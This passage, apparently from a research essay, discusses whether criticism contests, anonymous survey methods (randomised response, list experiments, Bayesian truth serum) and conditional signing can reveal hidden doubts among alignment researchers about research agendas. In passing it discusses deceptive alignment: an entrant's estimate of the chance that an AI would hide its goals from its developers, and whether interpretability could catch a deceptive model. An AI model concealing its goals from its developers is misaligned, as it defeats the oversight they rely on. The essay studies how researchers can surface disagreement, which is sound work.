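| Entries | 341 | Unknown | 135 |
| Winning entries | 31 | None | 6 |
| Winners mainly about a technical alignment agenda | 0 of 30 public entries | None | 0 |

These counts are based on the entries' titles and the organisers' summaries. The 31st winner in the first contest was a private critique that Sempere had sent to the organisation it criticised. Two of the other 30 were mainly about AI. Jennifer Lin reviewed a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and Haydn Belfield warned that well-meaning people could talk themselves into an arms race. Most of the rest were about charity evaluation, philosophy or the movement itself.

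*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists one winning entry about timelines and five about risk. The timelines entry argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. David Wheaton's entry on deceptive alignment came closest to criticising an agenda. He estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default hide its goals from its developers. If he is right, researchers who study scheming are working on an unlikely problem. But he was questioning whether the problem would arise, so someone who agrees with him could still think that these researchers' methods for detecting scheming work well.

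Open Philanthropy's questions left little room for a critique of interpretability or RLHF, so the lack of such critiques among its winners is weak evidence about what people doubted. Neither Casper's nor Segerie's 2023 critique of interpretability was among those winners. The 2022 contest was broader and accepted critiques of any theory or work in effective altruism, including alignment research by the movement's organisations. Some losing entries may have criticised alignment agendas, and the judges may have preferred other subjects.

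### Who entered

Neither contest's results show how many entrants had previously hidden their doubts. The most successful entrant, Alex Bates, won $25,000 in each contest, first for rebuilding and criticising the model GiveWell uses to compare charities, and then for an essay on how to handle uncertainty about AI risk. He had described himself as a relative outsider to effective altruism. He seems to have entered the first contest because he had useful skills, and there is no sign that he had been afraid to speak.

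Some insiders couldn't take part or chose not to. Open Philanthropy excluded its own staff and their close family, who might have known most about weaknesses in its thinking. One judge of the 2022 contest said the best criticism was never entered, because it would have been "unseemly" for its author to win.

The same judge read 170 entries and found that most of them repeated the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011. This repetition could help to correct pluralistic ignorance if the organisers published how many entries raised each objection. Otherwise, if 40 people independently submitted the same objection to interpretability, a contest that rewards originality might give a prize to one of them, and readers wouldn't learn about the other 39. Even with the count, readers couldn't work out what share of the field agreed, because people who enter a criticism contest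 are more critical than average and may be red teaming rather than giving their own views.

### Whether sponsors changed their minds

When a reader asked how much the winning essays had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that staff opinions varied and that he wouldn't say the essays had moved the judges "a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the judges had wanted the best challenges to their position. Another reader asked whether any particular essay had changed a judge's estimate or clarified a concept. Schukraft's announcement and reply give no example. Mowshowitz, who had written a rebuttal to the essay on financial markets, complained that nobody could tell which arguments had impressed the judges.

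Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated risks to humanity. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The institute hadn't written up the results for the contest, and Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million for its later research. A funder can therefore find strong challenges to its views without running a criticism contest.

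The clearest effect on a decision came from outside AI. An entry in the 2022 contest argued that GiveWell's model of deworming programmes underestimated how much the benefits fade over time. GiveWell agreed that correcting this would make the programmes look less cost-effective, and estimated that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million. The entry won only $1,000. GiveWell publishes its calculations, so a critic can change one number and see how a recommendation changes. Funders of alignment research rarely have calculations this precise for critics to correct.

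A contest that fails to change its sponsor's mind can also leave the sponsor overconfident. A commenter on Beckstead's announcement worried that outsiders didn't know the fund's reasons and would attack arguments it didn't rely on. The fund might then treat its unclaimed $1.5 million prize as strong evidence that it was right.

If a contest draws no convincing critique of an agenda, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the contest was to attract one. Suppose a sponsor thinks there is a 50% chance that the agenda has a serious flaw. If the contest had a 90% chance of drawing a convincing critique of a real flaw, and none arrives, the chance of a flaw drops to about 9%. If it had only a 20% chance, because the people who know about the flaw are too busy or too worried to enter, the chance of a flaw is still about 44%. A sponsor who treats the lack of critiques as strong evidence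 in the second case is overestimating how often doubters speak up.

Prizes can also mislead readers. One commenter on Schukraft's results thought that several winning essays were weak and feared that people would defer to them because of Open Philanthropy's high status. Schukraft had warned that the judges disagreed with some of the winners' conclusions and that other judges might have chosen differently. A reader who sees only the list of prizes could still overestimate how sceptical Open Philanthropy's staff are of AI risk.

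### Whether soliciting criticism is worth the cost

Some effective altruists think their movement already values criticism too highly, protecting critics and punishing people who try to do something. They argue that people treat criticism as good in itself and rarely ask whether a critique does more good than the work it interrupts. On this view, criticism hurts, and someone under attack may feel an urgent need to reply even when her other work matters more. Everyone can see if she ignores the critic, but hardly anyone will notice if she loses confidence and drops a promising project.

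Others reply that funders and leaders get too little criticism, while people with small or new projects get too much. Forum posts also don't go through formal peer review, so bad claims might influence funding if readers stopped looking for errors.

Whether criticism is worth a team's time depends partly on how often it works. Suppose that reading and answering a critique takes each member of a ten-person team two days, or 20 working days. If one critique in 50 saves the team a wasted year of about 2,500 working days, the average critique saves 50 days and is worth answering. If only one in 200 does, the average falls to 12.5 days, which is less than the time spent answering. The team can improve these odds by reading only the most promising critiques, but it may then miss a useful one from an unknown writer.

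Vaintrob and colleagues argue that charities need more criticism than businesses do. A company that makes a bad product loses money, whereas a charity can keep raising money without achieving much. They add that many of effective altruism's ideas are new and untested, especially those about the long-term future. Much alignment research is in a similar position, because it aims to control systems that don't exist yet.

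Weak feedback is a good reason to want criticism, but it also makes criticism harder to judge. If nobody can yet test whether interpretability will catch a deceptive AI, contest judges can't check whether its critics are right, and a prize may go to the most persuasive writer. Google DeepMind's researchers lost faith in sparse autoencoders largely because of their own experiments, so paying sceptics to run similar tests might change more minds than paying them to write essays.

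*AI safety prizes* (2026) asks which new prizes would help the field, and suggests that policy work is a poor fit because its quality is so subjective. Predictions about whether an agenda will reduce risk are subjective in much the same way. One commenter on the post thought that Open Philanthropy's highly paid criticism prizes "weren't that good", but that prizes are an excellent way to find talented people.

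Another approach is to make existing criticism easier to find. Entries in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) have a place for critiques, so a newcomer who looks up an agenda can see that it has opponents, even if its supporters write most of the posts about it. But listing published critiques doesn't reveal doubts that people have kept to themselves.

A contest aimed at hidden doubts about an alignment agenda could ask entrants, in confidence, whether they believed their own argument and whether they had previously kept the doubt to themselves. Judges independent of the field's funders could read anonymised entries, and winners could collect their money through an intermediary. If most entrants were outsiders or people who had already criticised the agenda openly, the contest would have produced more criticism without uncovering much hidden doubt.

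## Can indirect questions and published results reveal and correct hidden disagreement?

People may distort their answers slightly even in an anonymous survey. The commenter who gave his real probabilities in a survey about AI risk, despite his unease, put 65% on outcomes that he expected many reputable effective altruists to put at only 10%. In conversation, he had caught himself giving lower numbers to people he thought would be put off by high ones.

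If alignment researchers hide their doubts about an agenda, a survey will make the agenda look more popular than it is. Survey designers have tried to prevent this by making it impossible to tell from a person's answer what that person thinks, or by paying people to be honest.

### Hiding an answer behind a coin

In a randomised response survey, each person flips a coin and keeps the result secret. Suppose the question is whether they doubt that interpretability will make AI much safer. People who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and people who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from a doubter or from the coin, but the organisers can still estimate the total:

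true share = 2 × share who say "yes" − 1

If 100 of 125 respondents (80%) say "yes", about 62 of them do so because of the coin. Roughly 38 of the other 63 respondents must have meant it, so the estimate is that 60% would truthfully answer "yes".

The coin also adds noise. With 125 respondents, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 9 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. Reducing the margin to 9 points would take about 330 respondents, in a field that may have only a few hundred researchers. In a field of 300, the estimate could still be off by about 7 points even if everyone took part, whereas a direct count of honest answers would be exact.

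The protection is also only partial. If 60% of the field are doubters, someone who says "yes" has a 75% chance of being a doubter. Someone who says "no" reveals that she supports the agenda, but supporters of a popular agenda have little reason to mind being identified.

The bigger problem is that people may not follow the instructions. An enthusiast who gets heads has to say "yes" to a statement she rejects, and a nervous doubter may say "no" whatever the coin shows. If one in ten of the people who should say "yes" says "no" instead, the share of "yes" answers falls from 80% to 72%, and the estimated share of doubters falls from 60% to 44%. The organiser would then wrongly conclude that doubters were a minority.

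### Hiding an answer in a count

In a list experiment, the organisers split respondents at random into two groups and ask everyone how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. The first group gets four harmless statements, such as "I read more papers than forum posts". The second group gets the same four plus "I doubt that interpretability will make AI much safer". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, the extra 0.6 must come from the fifth statement, so about 60% of the second group agree with it.

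Most people find it easier to count statements than to follow a coin's orders, but the method needs far more respondents. Suppose each group has 62 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 1, which means they typically differ from the average by about one statement. The margin of error is then

1.96 × √(1/62 + 1/62) ≈ 0.35

or 35 percentage points. An estimate of 60% would be compatible with anything from 25% to 95%. To match the 14-point margin of the coin method, the organisers would need almost 800 respondents.

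They could reduce the noise by choosing harmless statements so that the number people agree with varies less, but this would also make individual answers less private. If everyone agreed with exactly one of the four, the margin would shrink to about 12 points, but anyone in the second group who answered "two" would reveal her doubt.

### Paying for honest answers

Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed a different approach in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what percentage of the others will give each answer. They then earn a score that is high if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the formula as

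score = log (share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them up.

Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers say they doubt an agenda and 60 say they support it. Each doubter predicts that 45% will express doubt, and each supporter predicts 20%. The geometric mean of these predictions is about 27.7%, so "doubt" scores ln(40 ÷ 27.7), or 0.37. The corresponding mean for "support" is about 68.9%, so that answer scores −0.14.

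Supporters had reason to answer truthfully because they didn't know the result when they answered. A supporter thinks 80% of the field agree with her. She expects doubters to guess a lower figure, which would pull the average prediction below 80% and make "support" surprisingly common. A doubter thinks 45% share her doubt and expects supporters to guess a lower figure, so she expects "doubt" to be surprisingly common. Each therefore expects to score better by telling the truth.

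The truth serum works only if people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. A doubter who feels completely alone may not do so. If she predicts that 5% of respondents will report doubts, and thinks everyone else predicts the same, she expects her answer to score zero whether or not she admits her own doubts, so she gains nothing by being honest. The method may therefore be weakest in the textbook case of pluralistic ignorance, where each person thinks she is the only exception.

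The mathematical proof also assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, updates them perfectly, and expects the others to be honest. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents meet these conditions, so they tested the method. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. Some participants were told that the top-scoring third of them on the truth serum would each get $25. The rest were asked to be honest and had the same chance of winning $25 by lottery. The first group claimed to recognise fewer fake items and about as many real ones. This held even when they could earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

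The participants got only a brief, nontechnical explanation that the scoring rewards honesty, so people score higher on average by telling the truth. To make this believable, the explanation included that an MIT professor had invented the method and that *Science* had published it. In another experiment, people who got no explanation claimed fewer fake items as they went along, which suggests that they learned from their payments. But people have little at stake when they claim to know a term that doesn't exist, and a researcher who thinks she could lose a job by answering honestly is unlikely to risk it for $25.

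Psychologists have used the truth serum in an anonymous survey of their own profession, which asked 2,155 academics at American universities whether they had used various questionable research practices. For some of them, the size of a donation to charity depended on their truth-serum scores, so the organisers could reward honesty while keeping answers anonymous. In this group, 35% admitted presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27% of the rest. The groups differed little in admitting that they had failed to report everything they had measured (about 67% and 63%), a practice most respondents considered defensible.

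The incentive seems to have mattered most for the practices that people found hardest to defend. Doubting interpretability is far easier to defend than faking data, so an incentive for honesty might barely change alignment researchers' answers. That result would suggest that they were already being frank in ordinary anonymous surveys.

### A survey for a few hundred researchers

The list experiment is unsuitable for a field this small. Randomised response is usable, but only for detecting large gaps between how many researchers have doubts and how many they think do. If it estimated that 60% had doubts and researchers guessed 40% on average, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance in the coin flips, but if they guessed 50%, it would not be.

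The organisers would also struggle to find out whether researchers were answering candidly. They could ask half of 125 respondents directly and have the other half use a private coin flip to disguise their individual answers. But the difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the comparison would probably miss a doubt that a tenth of the field was hiding.

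The best option is probably a direct anonymous question with truth-serum scoring, run by someone with no stake in any agenda. This method adds no random noise, and it asks respondents for their own view and the percentage of peers they think share it, the two answers needed to measure pluralistic ignorance. By definition, an answer scores well when it is more common than the group predicted. AE Studio has already surveyed people's own views and their guesses about peers, and it donated to charity for each eligible respondent. Repeating its survey with this method would need only small changes, asking for the guesses as percentages and making the donations depend on the scores.

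The organisers could add one more question from the psychologists' survey, which asked what share of people who had used a practice would admit it. If 30% of alignment researchers admit to a doubt, and respondents think 60% of doubters would admit it in a survey, the implied share of doubters is 30% ÷ 0.6, or 50%. This estimate is only as accurate as the 60% figure, which is a guess about peers.

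No published survey seems to have used any of these methods to ask about an alignment agenda. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists projects on artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. None of the methods would correct for people who don't respond, or for a sample that leaves out the senior researchers whom everyone else has in mind.

### What happens when people learn the truth

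If a survey found that researchers underestimate their colleagues' doubts, the obvious next step would be to tell them. Schroeder and Prentice's experiment with Princeton students is an early test of whether this changes behaviour. Students watched a seven-minute video of social scenes involving alcohol, then had a 20-minute discussion. Four to six months later, those who had discussed how they misjudge one another reported an average of 3.1 drinks a week, compared with about 5 for those who had discussed responsible decisions.

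The evidence is weaker than this difference suggests. Only 143 of the 452 students completed the follow-up, because Schroeder and Prentice had to stop collecting answers when the student newspaper wrote about the project. The result was barely statistically significant. Schroeder and Prentice had also assigned whole residential groups to one discussion or the other, and students who live together may drink together, which makes a chance difference more likely. They didn't follow the students any further, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

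The discussion also didn't work by correcting students' guesses. At the start, students rated the average student's comfort with drinking 0.78 points above their own on the 11-point scale. By the follow-up, this gap had shrunk to 0.25 points, with about the same reduction in both groups. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that the discussion instead weakened the pressure to conform by showing students that support for heavy drinking was not unanimous. If so, published surveys of alignment researchers should report the spread of opinions as well as the average. A junior researcher may find it easier to speak if she knows that a quarter of her colleagues have serious doubts, even if she had guessed the average opinion correctly.

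A trial in Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically have the final say over whether their wives work, tested the idea on that more consequential choice. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. When a randomly chosen part of the sample learned the true level of support, those men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, although signing up had a cost. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

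This is better evidence than the Princeton result because it covers job searches as well as stated attitudes, and because Bursztyn and colleagues randomly chose who got the information. It can't show whether the effect lasted beyond those four months. Bursztyn and colleagues also found that the men underestimated support even among men from their own social setting, such as neighbours. Alignment researchers who live and work close together therefore can't assume that they know one another's views.

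A later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the underestimate but found markedly different patterns on how a woman's job affects her family. People can misjudge their peers on a general question but not on a more specific one, or the reverse. A survey that asks only whether interpretability is "promising" could likewise miss a misperception of peers' views on whether it will catch a deceptive model.

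### Why a correction can fail

People don't always believe survey results, because they weigh them against everything they have seen their colleagues do. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* notes that even successful corrections rarely move people's guesses all the way to the true figure, and suggests explaining how people came to be misled. An alignment researcher who reads that 60% of her colleagues doubt an agenda may dismiss the survey as unrepresentative. She may find it more credible if she also reads that supporters write most of the posts about that agenda.

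Others accept the correction and still don't act on it. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes a study in which college students learned that they had misjudged how much their peers engaged in behaviour that risks HIV infection. Over the next six months, women reported fewer sexual partners and men reported using condoms more, but neither reported talking more with partners about safe sex, although this had been one of their goals. In another study, men learned that their peers approved of standing up for women more than they had thought. Learning this wasn't enough to make them intervene when a woman faced sexism, though seeing someone else intervene seemed to help.

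Both failures involved an uncomfortable confrontation. Voicing a doubt about a colleague's research is more like such a confrontation than like signing up for a job service. The count also doesn't show who the remaining supporters are. If a researcher learns that 60% of the field share her doubt, she can expect fewer hostile replies, but the head of her team may still be among the other 40%.

Publishing survey results could make doubters less willing to speak if they learn that they are rarer than they thought, for example 15% of researchers rather than 30%. If a survey found that most researchers doubt interpretability, newcomers might also abandon it without looking at the arguments, and the next survey would then find even more doubters.

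Anyone who publishes a survey could test the effect of publishing it by showing the results to half of the respondents first. With about 62 people in each half, this trial could probably detect a rise from 10% to 30% in the share who voice a doubt over the next few months, but not a rise from 10% to 20%. In a field this small, respondents who have seen the results might also share them with those who haven't. AE Studio published researchers' views alongside their guesses about each other's views in 2024, but doesn't seem to have checked later whether the guesses improved.

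### Signing only if others sign

Conditional signing lets critics state doubts openly without anyone having to go first. A critic signs a public statement, but an intermediary keeps her name secret until enough other people have signed. If too few do, the intermediary destroys the list.

An intermediary who collects conditional signatures can solve the problem in Granovetter's threshold model, where doubters wait for one another to speak. Take the group of 100 in which one person spoke and the rest stayed silent, because each of them needed at least two others and the most cautious needed 99. Suppose each person privately tells the intermediary how many fellow signatories she needs, and the intermediary looks for the largest group in which everyone's condition is met. That group is all 100 people, since each would have 99 fellow signatories, which is enough even for the most cautious. The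 number of visible critics rises from one to 100, although everyone has the same fears as before.

Open letters often use a single threshold instead, because it is simpler to explain. But suppose the organiser promises to publish at 50 signatures and only 40 people sign, each of whom would have gone public with 20 others. The letter isn't published, and the 40 never learn about one another. Letting each person set their own threshold avoids this problem. It also suits a small field, because the method doesn't estimate anything and so doesn't need a large sample. Ten signatures from people who work on an agenda could be enough to show a newcomer that doubting it is respectable.

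A doubter may care about who else signs rather than how many do. A doctoral student might want two team leaders on the list and not mind whether 10 or 40 other students join them. An intermediary could accept conditions like this, though a very specific one could reveal who set it. Someone also has to check that the signatories are real, since a supporter of the agenda could otherwise submit invented names to trigger publication and expose the critics. The list can also leak, as the names of ICLR's reviewers did. A leak before the threshold is reached would expose signatories without the support they had required.

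The signatories also need to agree on the wording. If they doubt an agenda for different reasons, a statement they can all sign may be too vague to be useful. Separate statements would be clearer, but each would have fewer signatures.

Researchers are willing to sign joint statements, as they did with "Pacing the Frontier", but that letter was about the speed of AI development. No conditional statement about a technical alignment agenda seems to have been published. An attempt could have failed without becoming public, because the intermediary promises to reveal nothing if too few people sign.
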